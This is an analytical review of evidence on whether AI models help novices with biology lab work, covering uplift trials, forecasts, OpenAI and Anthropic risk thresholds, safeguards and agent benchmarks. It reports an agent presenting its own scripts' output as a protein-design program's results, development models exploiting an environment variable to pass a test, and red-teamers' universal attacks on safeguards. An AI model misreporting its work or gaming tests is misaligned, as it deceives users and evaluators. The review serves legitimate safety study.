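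The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is reason for some suspicion. However, three alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. For the whole core sequence, the main model gives an uplift of 1.32. That would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to 8.7%, so more than nine in ten beginners would still fail in the time allowed.

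The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average. The p-value for the difference in success rates was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, with a p-value of 0.025. Both p-values come from tests for a benefit only. Tests that also allowed for harm would roughly double them, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

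Completion rates also don't show how far people got before they failed. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group had reached the step. The exception was the last step of the second core task. This progress matters because people who get further in eight weeks might finish if they had twelve. The finding also makes it less likely that AI was useless.

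But 21 out of 22 is less decisive than it sounds, because the steps are not separate experiments. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four, so a group that starts more tasks will tend to lead at every later step. Some of the early steps were also easy, such as starting the task or asking for any materials at all. In the second core task, people with AI made their first request sooner than the others but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate, so part of their apparent progress was only a quicker start, sometimes with the wrong materials.

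### Which tools the beginners had

The paper's methods section shows that this was a trial of chatbots. Participants in the AI group could use OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The researchers blocked all other AI products, and their list of permitted products includes no AI agent.

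Participants averaged 23 messages a day, and 60% uploaded at least one image. Some of these companies' applications could already search the web or run short programs, so a few participants may have had a little of the help that agents give. But participants did the observing and most of the revising themselves. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their results to systems that add tools to a model, such as tools that automate laboratory work.

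A smaller study came slightly closer to testing an agent. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, who had never worked in a wet lab. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five had only the internet, while the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model with its "deep research" mode, which searches the web by itself and then writes a report.

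On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. This threefold difference could be due to chance. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, a random split would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the effect of AI harder to isolate. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the group without AI, but its account of the attempts adds up to two.

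The pilot is more useful for its observations of how volunteers worked with the models. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound often told volunteers to press a red button when the equipment had none. The o1 model did not have this problem, but users said that reading its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies of this kind should stop aiming for statistical significance and focus on how AI helps or fails to help. They also advised choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI. The Active Site trial shows the problem with that advice. If hardly anyone completes the task even with AI, a moderate benefit won't show up in the number of completions. A trial needs tasks of medium difficulty or a careful record of partial progress.

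### The same question at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied biology that people can do entirely on a computer. Most of the team worked at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions from several benchmarks over two months. They switched between working with and without AI, so that each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. Another 47 participants had a background in science or engineering and could program. They typically did one long task each and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

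People with AI could consult several models and check their answers against each other. They could also use Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, but only once an hour. This went a little beyond plain chatbots, though people still ran the project themselves.

AI raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, repeats the figure. However, 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053 (0.05 ÷ 0.95), and multiplying these by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. The success rate therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5. This is still a large effect, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

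On the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test from 2025, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Experts without AI had scored about 22%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, they scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The comparison somewhat favors the beginners, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

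Beginners using AI models often scored lower than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of the people using them. Participants who deferred to the models more tended to do better. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general exam on which people with AI beat the best model, but that result is less reliable because a few participants had found questions from the exam online.

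AI did not help on one of the tasks. Everyone who did it, with or without AI, received the scientific paper it was based on, and the two groups scored about the same (53.4% with AI and 58.2% without). The likely reason, which Zhang and colleagues also suggest, is that the paper provided much of the information that people would otherwise have got from AI. If so, much of AI's value on the other tasks came from finding the right information, which is part of the knowledge barrier. The evidence is flawed, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

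Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder such use. This is worrying, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the measure depends on what participants happened to write in their notes. People paid by the hour to answer exam questions also may not ask for the things safeguards are meant to stop.

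### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap between results on computers and in the laboratory. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and that assessments of AI risk neglect this. Some results of the Active Site trial support her argument. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that seeing a technique may teach it better than reading about it. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

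The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. If a lack of manual skill were the whole explanation, one would expect AI to help with the computer analysis but not with the bench work. Yet AI gave the largest gain in percentage points in cell culture, which depends on clean handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Beginners traditionally learn these skills from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed the task without one. The AI group did worse only in the second core task, which involved the most computer analysis.

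*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, offered a reason based on the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for that task. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list before starting work at the bench, and the original analysis counted 56 people as having done so. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the hands-on work seemed to be the obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several items, only some of them right. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded.

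On the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded once they had the right materials, compared with 12 of 29 (41%) on the new count. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters because beginners write a lot of them.

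This changes the reading of the trial a good deal, but the hands-on work was still difficult. Of the 29 people who started with the right materials and method, 17 failed. If all 60 members of the AI group who requested materials had started that way and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have finished this task instead of 12, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. Even that may be too hopeful, because the people who found the right approach in 2025 were probably more capable than the rest. The third core task, at which only 18% of the AI group succeeded, would remain just as hard unless better advice helped there too.

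Asking new models old questions is also different from running a new trial, because a user can ignore or misread a correct answer, or fail to ask the next question. Only a trial with people working in a laboratory can show how often that happens.

Users may get better at using AI, just as models may improve. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in how to use AI, yet some people hardly used it during the eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But heavier users were no more successful at cell culture, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this, but nearly all their participants were near the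 bottom of the experience scale, so the trial could hardly have detected it.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median prediction that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

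Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They knew the work best but thought it much easier for beginners than it was, perhaps because they had forgotten how long it took them to learn. Their medians imply an uplift of about 1.3, the smallest of the three groups and near the pooled estimate of 1.42, while the superforecasters' medians imply an uplift of 2. The virologists therefore misjudged how well beginners would do more than how much AI would help them, though with only 17 virologists this may be partly chance.

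Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters about the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results of the trial and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

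That is a small change for a result that surprised most of them. It makes sense if they thought that what beginners can do in eight weeks is only a minor part of the danger. Their answer to a hypothetical question also fits this explanation. They put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a repeat trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. In their view, a fivefold increase in success in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, so much of the risk would still depend on other things.

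The forecasters' median forecast for the AI group in an actual repeat of the trial was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These figures may be too low, because they were made before Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to advice that newer models get right, though the same forecasters had already overestimated AI once.

### The trials still to come

No larger published trial has tested agents, or experienced biologists using AI, in the laboratory. The September review still relied on the same two February studies for its account of how AI affects beginners. Newer tests tend not to involve people. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, for example, introduced a benchmark in November 2026 that measures agents on their own, using 100 routine tasks in interpreting laboratory data. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial and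 that the method could be extended to other skill levels, such as doctoral students, and to specialised biological software.

METR published an essay by one of the trial's researchers on why such work is slow. A team of four took more than a year to prepare and run the trial, whereas companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. AI companies launched four new leading models during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. Money was a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who could organise a study with 153 participants. The trial cost $1.9 million, while the researcher estimates that LAB-Bench, a test made up of biology questions, cost about $2.9 million. The researcher suggests that AI companies could pool funds for permanent teams.

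The essay also acknowledges that the trial tested only whether beginners can do laboratory work with AI that they could not do without it. Studies of skilled teams would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed standard of success when they attempt something new. Research closer to real threats also needs stricter oversight. The lack of such studies is still a serious gap, because many specialists worry more about capable actors than about beginners.

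Trials may understate or overstate how much AI helps people outside them. Results would be too low if participants were slow to learn how to use a model well, or if other companies took months to build the tools that make it more useful. Results can also be too high. Participants in the Active Site trial, for instance, had a stocked laboratory that most people could not easily get.

Because trials are slow, what a company can safely do while waiting for results depends on how it releases its model. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, and the essay considers a few months of somewhat higher risk tolerable when misuse is unlikely. A company cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Safeguards also take months to build and test, so the essay urges companies to think in advance about which results would require them and to have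 them ready before a trial shows an urgent need.

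## ChatGPT agent and the risk thresholds of AI developers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, it treated the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a rating that commits the company to stronger safeguards against misuse. It had never applied the rating in this field before, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI made the decision without results from a laboratory trial. Active Site's trial with beginners was still under way, and its participants could not use agents. A month earlier, OpenAI executives had already told Axios that they expected models to reach this level soon, as Fortune (2025) reported.

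OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with ChatGPT agent, describes it as a combination of two tools that OpenAI already offered separately. Deep research ran many web searches in a row and wrote up the findings, while Operator controlled a remote browser, clicking through websites as a person would. OpenAI added a terminal, which let the model run code and analyse data, and connections to a user's own accounts, such as Google Drive. The underlying model belonged to the same family as o3, so comparing ChatGPT agent with o3 gives a rough idea of what the tools added.

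The product fell short of a full agent in two ways. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory at launch, fearing that a malicious web page could trick the agent into leaking what it remembered, which limited the agent's ability to carry work over between sessions. OpenAI also trained the agent to ask the user before buying anything or sending an email.

### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. A later system card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026), defines them most plainly. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

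The High threshold therefore concerns help for novices, while the first half of the Critical definition concerns help for experts. The second half applies only to AI agents. Both levels cover chemistry as well as biology, but OpenAI relies mainly on biology tests because it considers that biological threats could be more severe. A High rating is thus only indirect evidence about chemical weapons.

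OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, although it wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The company considered its earlier models to be on the cusp of High already, and it reasoned that several recent improvements in a row could bring a model to that threshold, even if each might look minor by itself.

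This is a sensible rule, because a company that compares each model only with the last one may never act. But the rule also makes the exact moment to act somewhat arbitrary. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post from the week after the release, OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in its earlier models either, and had never explained why o3, which scored high on virology questions, did not give meaningful help. OpenAI's answer seems to be that o3 fell just short, but its published results do not show by how much.

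### What the tools added

SecureBio, which helped build the Virology Capabilities Test, examined ChatGPT agent before its release. Eight of its staff used a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. They found it better than o3 on tasks that benefit a lot from finding and comparing several sources, and about as good on tasks that benefit little.

The troubleshooting tests fall into the first group. SecureBio picked 25 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, 15 that o3 usually got wrong and 10 easier ones as a control. Like o3, the agent got the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. In OpenAI's own run of 350 virology questions, the agent also did no better than earlier models, even with browsing. This is roughly what one would expect, since SecureBio and its partners had designed such questions to be hard to look up.

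On a version of ProtocolQA with open answers instead of multiple choice, ChatGPT agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model in the comparison but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI had previously reported that o3 scored 43% on this test with browsing. That score fell after the company did more to remove contamination (marks earned by finding the answers online).

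Contamination makes tests of agents hard to interpret, because an agent may look up an answer instead of working it out. A score obtained that way doesn't measure whether the model can reason about a failed experiment. It is still relevant to how much the model would help a user, since a correct answer is useful wherever it came from. But that help also depends on whether the user could have found the answer without AI, which tests of a model on its own can't show.

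The agent's clearest advantage came on World-Class Biology, a very hard SecureBio benchmark. SecureBio chose ten questions that o3 typically failed and whose answers had to be found in a single publication or a particular set of them. The agent got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If every question had a 15% chance of success, luck alone would produce four or more correct answers about 5% of the time, so the gain is probably real. Because of how the questions were chosen, the result shows that the agent was better at this kind of literature search, but not how much better it was at biology in general.

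An accident during the testing supports the same reading. While SecureBio was running two other benchmarks, the agent stopped using long chains of searching, reasoning and running code, and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores dropped below o3's. There were only 20 questions, but the drop suggests that the agent's advantage came from working in many steps rather than from a better underlying model.

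SecureBio also set tasks that required the agent to act on a computer. The agent wrote code for a routine piece of DNA design almost perfectly in nearly every run. It partly succeeded at a simulated task in acquiring a pathogen, getting past an error that had stopped earlier models. It did badly with a specialised protein-design program, which it could not install, so it wrote its own scripts and presented their output as the program's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

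That failure matters for the argument about self-correction because an agent that hits an obstacle and tries something else looks, from outside, like one recovering from an error. Here the substitute was worthless, and the report hid this. A skilled biologist might have asked how the sequences were made, but a beginner would have had little reason to and would have carried the error into the next stage of the work.

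OpenAI also asked seven outside specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to use the helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They found it close to an expert on questions of knowledge but weaker on tasks that required it to act, perhaps because of incomplete answers and technical faults. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and for scientists from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement. Some of the agent's mistakes could have wasted months of a moderately experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

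These opinions were formed in an afternoon and not checked in a laboratory, but they agree with the tests. By July 2025 the tools had made a difference to the knowledge barrier, where information existed but was hard to find. Two of SecureBio's virologists also noted that the agent could handle background, experimental design and practical advice in one request, which is some help with planning. There was little evidence that the tools made people better able to carry out a project.

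To test for the Critical level, OpenAI hired Signature Science, a national-security contractor, whose experts tried to get the model's help with designing new threats. The model could pull together published research, but the experts found no significant help beyond existing resources and rated none of its attempts Critical.

### A safety case that depends on safeguards

AI Lab Watch pointed out that OpenAI's argument for release changed with ChatGPT agent. The company had previously maintained that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. It now argued that the system was safe because of its safeguards, which made them "load-bearing". If they failed, OpenAI could no longer claim that the model was unable to do much harm.

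OpenAI used several safeguards. It trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use biology. Automated monitors checked users' messages, the agent's use of tools and its final answers, and could block any of them. OpenAI also reviewed accounts, with biologists helping to judge suspicious cases, and could ban users or alert the police. It offered rewards to researchers who found and reported weaknesses. A separate programme would give vetted scientists fuller answers.

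In OpenAI's tests, training alone produced safe responses to 88% of difficult prompts from specialists trying to get unsafe ones. The main monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in another difficult set. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of dangerous requests would get past both (0.12 × 0.16). That figure is only an illustration, since the two tests used different prompts. A request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor, which would raise the share. But OpenAI chose hard cases for both tests, so the safeguards should do better on ordinary traffic.

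The monitor's caution also leads it to flag legitimate biology. On the same difficult set, only about 65% of what it flagged was dangerous.

Outsiders found gaps in the safeguards before the release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, discovered seven "universal" attacks, each of which worked across many requests, and OpenAI patched all seven. Transformer called this the first known case of a government body directly making a model safer. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested for 40 hours and found three weaknesses that defeated some of the defences but not all. It still thought the product was more resistant than other models it had tested comparably. AI Lab Watch was less reassured because it was unclear how hard the next gap would be to find after the repairs. It thought the weakest assumption was that users could not persistently get past the safeguards.

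The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, welcomed the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its consultant Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and offered the approach as a model for other developers. She also left several questions open, including how quickly the company could detect and stop a malicious user.

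Teran's optimism about detection rests on OpenAI's conclusion that a person would need to use the system persistently for weeks or months to cause severe harm. Long use gives a monitor many chances to notice. If each of 50 conversations had a 5% chance of drawing attention, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This assumes that the conversations are independent, but a monitor that misses a pattern once may miss it every time. The weeks-or-months estimate came from a scenario that OpenAI built with biosecurity experts, so it is an informed judgement rather than something OpenAI "discovered", as Teran puts it. It may also soon be out of date, because agents shorten projects.

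OpenAI's restraint in releasing ChatGPT agent was voluntary. A week earlier, xAI had launched its Grok 4 model without publishing any safety information, and Transformer reported that outside testers got dangerous chemical-weapons instructions from it. Each company's thresholds bind only that company, which also decides which tests count.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic had made a similar choice eight weeks earlier, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 had it.

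Both companies therefore treated doubt as enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic's doubt came partly from a small trial, described in the model's system card, in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. That is an uplift by a factor of about 2.5, but on a paper exercise, with the limits that RAND's study had already shown such exercises to have. OpenAI based its rating mainly on tests of the agent alone and on expert opinion. ASL-3 also included protection against theft of the model, a subject on which AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI's system card offered a single paragraph with no substance.

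In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic divided chemical and biological danger into two threat models. One concerns people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of weapons. The other concerns capable groups with expert support that want to make something new and far more destructive. OpenAI's High and Critical levels similarly separate helping novices from extending what experts can do. But Anthropic defines its second threat model by who gets the help and how bad the result could be, whereas an AI model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level if it needs no expert.

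### OpenAI's ratings in 2026

By 2026, High had become the normal rating for OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) applied it to all three models in the family, including the cheapest. The company gave the same rating to the updated GPT-5.6 models in August and to GPT-6 Astra in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as High in November. OpenAI has not rated any of these models Critical in biology and chemistry.

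The same rating can lead to very different safeguards. OpenAI also rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life scientists, High but below Critical. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and ran no monitor to block its answers in real time, though the model still had to refuse malicious requests for help with weapons. The main safeguard was restricting access to approved organisations.

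The tests behind the High rating are narrower than its definition. OpenAI assumes that one of the main bottlenecks for a novice is learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and it tests the model's knowledge of this work with four sets of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the scores below. The last column counts every refusal as correct, which sets an upper limit on what the model might know.

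| Test | OpenAI's threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four as above the threshold, the same number as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tacit-knowledge result depends on how refusals are counted. That test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to about 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors. To reach 80%, the model would have needed to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. It was right on about 86% of the questions it did answer. If the refused questions were no harder, it would have got nearly 14 of them right. OpenAI's reading is therefore reasonable, though the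 questions a model refuses may well differ from the others.

All four tests measure knowledge. The model reads about a problem and answers, without having to run anything, order anything or keep a project going, so it could pass all four as a chatbot. The Active Site trial cast doubt on whether such scores translate into "meaningful help for a novice." OpenAI allows for this doubt by describing the High rating as precautionary and adding that laboratory studies may eventually change its conclusion.

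It is also considering retiring two of the four tests, because the models may have come close to the maximum scores. Scores near the maximum can support a decision to keep the safeguards, but they can't show how much more capable the next model is.

### Rating an agent by what it does

The tests for Critical are closer to the work agents do. OpenAI gives the model data, a place to run code and, in some tests, web search or specialised biological software, and asks it to predict the results of real experiments. In one test, the model sees 5,000 examples of the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, then ranks 1,100 new ones by how well they package. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, much better than a simple baseline of 0.288 but short of the threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, so the new generation of model did no better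 on this test. Astra also fell short on three new tests built from unpublished data. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) listed the same four tests for its next life-sciences model.

The thresholds for such tests are not settled. For a test in which the model must pick the one protein in five that binds to a target, OpenAI proposed 50% as the level of concern in June 2026 but used 30% in August. For a DNA-design test, the required win rate over a free design program rose from 80% to 90%. OpenAI's models scored below both the old and new thresholds, so the changes did not alter any rating. The company calls its thresholds indicative and bases them partly on surveys of outside experts, 14 of them for the newest tests.

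OpenAI retired both of these tests in September. In the protein test, some development versions of the model had inferred from a variable name in the computer environment that only one candidate could be right. An agent with access to a computer can find clues like this that a written question would not contain. The final model scored 0.0% on that test, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the final model is more capable, the test was probably not measuring the ability it was meant to measure.

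These four tests also cover only half of the definition of Critical. They concern prediction and design, but a model can also be Critical if it completes the full engineering cycle by itself, and none of the tests involves a whole project from beginning to end. OpenAI does name several bottlenecks on the way to Critical, and failing at design is some evidence that a model can't complete the full cycle, since the cycle would include design. That evidence is weaker for an agent that could repeat a known design very reliably.

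Outside evaluators now report models' knowledge and agentic abilities separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) divides its benchmarks into "knowledge" and "agentic". GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test questions it answered, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. One agentic test required the model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone. It scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, beating the published results on some. Overall, SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological capability. Several developers' system cards also draw on ABC-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use biology software.

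SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its outer filters switched off, hardly ever refused one class of hazardous request that earlier models had always refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Every version blocked these requests when the full set of filters was on, so no ordinary user would have encountered the problem. The case shows that a safeguard can weaken unintentionally from one model to the next, which matters more now that the argument for release depends on safeguards.

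Cybersecurity ratings can be based on what a model does. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in that field because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Evaluators can watch a model do this because the whole task takes place on computers. An equivalent test in biology would need a laboratory, and a dangerous version of it would be unacceptable.

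Simulation partly solves this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the High tests, the Critical tests and additional assessments included for information. One exploratory evaluation, by Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The task, as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), was to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results. This is closer to the second half of the Critical definition than a question about a failed experiment is. But a simulated laboratory contains only the failures its designers thought to include, so it tests planning much better than execution.

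## Tests of agents on biology software: ABC-Bench and RAND

All four tests behind OpenAI's High rating end when the model answers a question. In an agent benchmark, the model has to produce something that works, such as a design, a program or a calculated value. The testers set a goal and give the model a computer on which it can run programs, often with specialised software and web access. The model works until it submits a finished product, which the testers grade. *Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems* similarly distinguishes question sets that test knowledge from complex tasks that require interaction with an environment.

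The approach comes from software engineering. According to *biosecbench surveillance*, it became popular with SWE-bench, in which agents repair real faults in public programs and the testers run the repaired code. Biology is harder to grade this way. A program can check within seconds whether a DNA design meets its written specification, but only an experiment can show whether the molecule works as intended.

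Anthropic points out that an agent evaluation tests the model together with its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. A good model in a clumsy harness can score badly, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model lacks the ability.

### Designing DNA and programming a robot

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio's benchmark for agents, tested eight models on three tasks, ten times per task. A program graded the results against fixed criteria on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit for each criterion met.

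One task was to design short pieces of DNA that would join into a given longer sequence, which molecular biologists do routinely. Another was to write a program for a liquid-handling robot, a machine that measures and mixes small volumes, to join such pieces together. For this second task, the agent could search the web and test its program in the manufacturer's simulator.

For comparison, the researchers hired biologists who had at least two years of Python programming experience and either a doctorate or equivalent industry experience. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. In total, they spent 175 hours on the benchmark.

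| | DNA-fragment design | Robot control code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Experts (mean) | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Every model beat the experts' average on both the DNA design and robot programming tasks. Six of the eight outscored every expert on the robot task, and two scored perfectly in all ten runs. The models did not rank in a consistent order, though. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did better than GPT-5.4 at DNA design but worse than every other model at programming the robot. The models did worst on the third, dual-use task, for which no published method existed, and several refused it altogether.

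Liu and colleagues think good documentation explains the high scores. The scientific literature covers this kind of DNA design thoroughly, and the robot's programming instructions are public. Still, an agent that finds a published method, adapts it to a particular case and gets the code to run has done more than a chatbot that recites the method. It removes a small part of the planning barrier, but only where someone has already written the method down.

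### Three runs on a real robot

The researchers also tried the robot task in a laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* dates the experiment to June 2025, when o4-mini was among the best models available. Sequencing confirmed that the robot joined the DNA correctly in all three attempts.

A human assistant had a large part in this. The assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit and live photographs of the robot's work surface, and told it where each ingredient was. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. The assistant then loaded the program onto the robot and, if it failed to start, pasted the error message back to the model. The DNA was a test piece that the manufacturer includes in the kit to show that the kit works, so nobody had to choose a design or worry about the quality of the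 starting material, two common sources of trouble in real experiments.

Most of the model's mistakes were wrong names for equipment or wrong commands for the robot's gripper, and it consistently fixed these after seeing the error message once. Liu and colleagues noticed that the model succeeded more often here than in their simulator tests. They suspect that it did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas here the human assistant kept returning errors until the program ran. If so, the model succeeded partly because a person insisted on a check that it tended to skip.

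Three successes in three runs are also consistent with a fairly unreliable agent. An agent that succeeded only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The runs do show that an agent's program can work on real equipment. For this one procedure, the robot also removed the need for manual dexterity.

### RAND's test of choosing and operating tools

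Much biological software is harder to use than a robot with a public manual. RAND's June 2026 study cites an index of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019, many of which have no convenient interface. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents could get a user past these first obstacles. They tested seven leading models, some of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them).

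The first part of the study tested how well agents choose tools. The researchers wrote 61 questions and asked each one both with and without a list of 53 tools to choose from. Agents could search the web and attempted every question three times. Thirty-two of the questions asked which tool performs a certain function. Many models scored at or near 80% on these, with or without the list. Guessing from the list would have been right about 2% of the time, or slightly more often where several tools were acceptable.

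The other 29 questions set the choice within a design scenario that carried some risk, and every model did worse on them. Part of the drop came from closed models' frequent refusals and content filters, but models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. Lee and colleagues caution that the scenarios didn't reuse the first set of questions, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of context alone. Still, agents seem to be better at remembering what a tool is for than at recognising when a project needs it.

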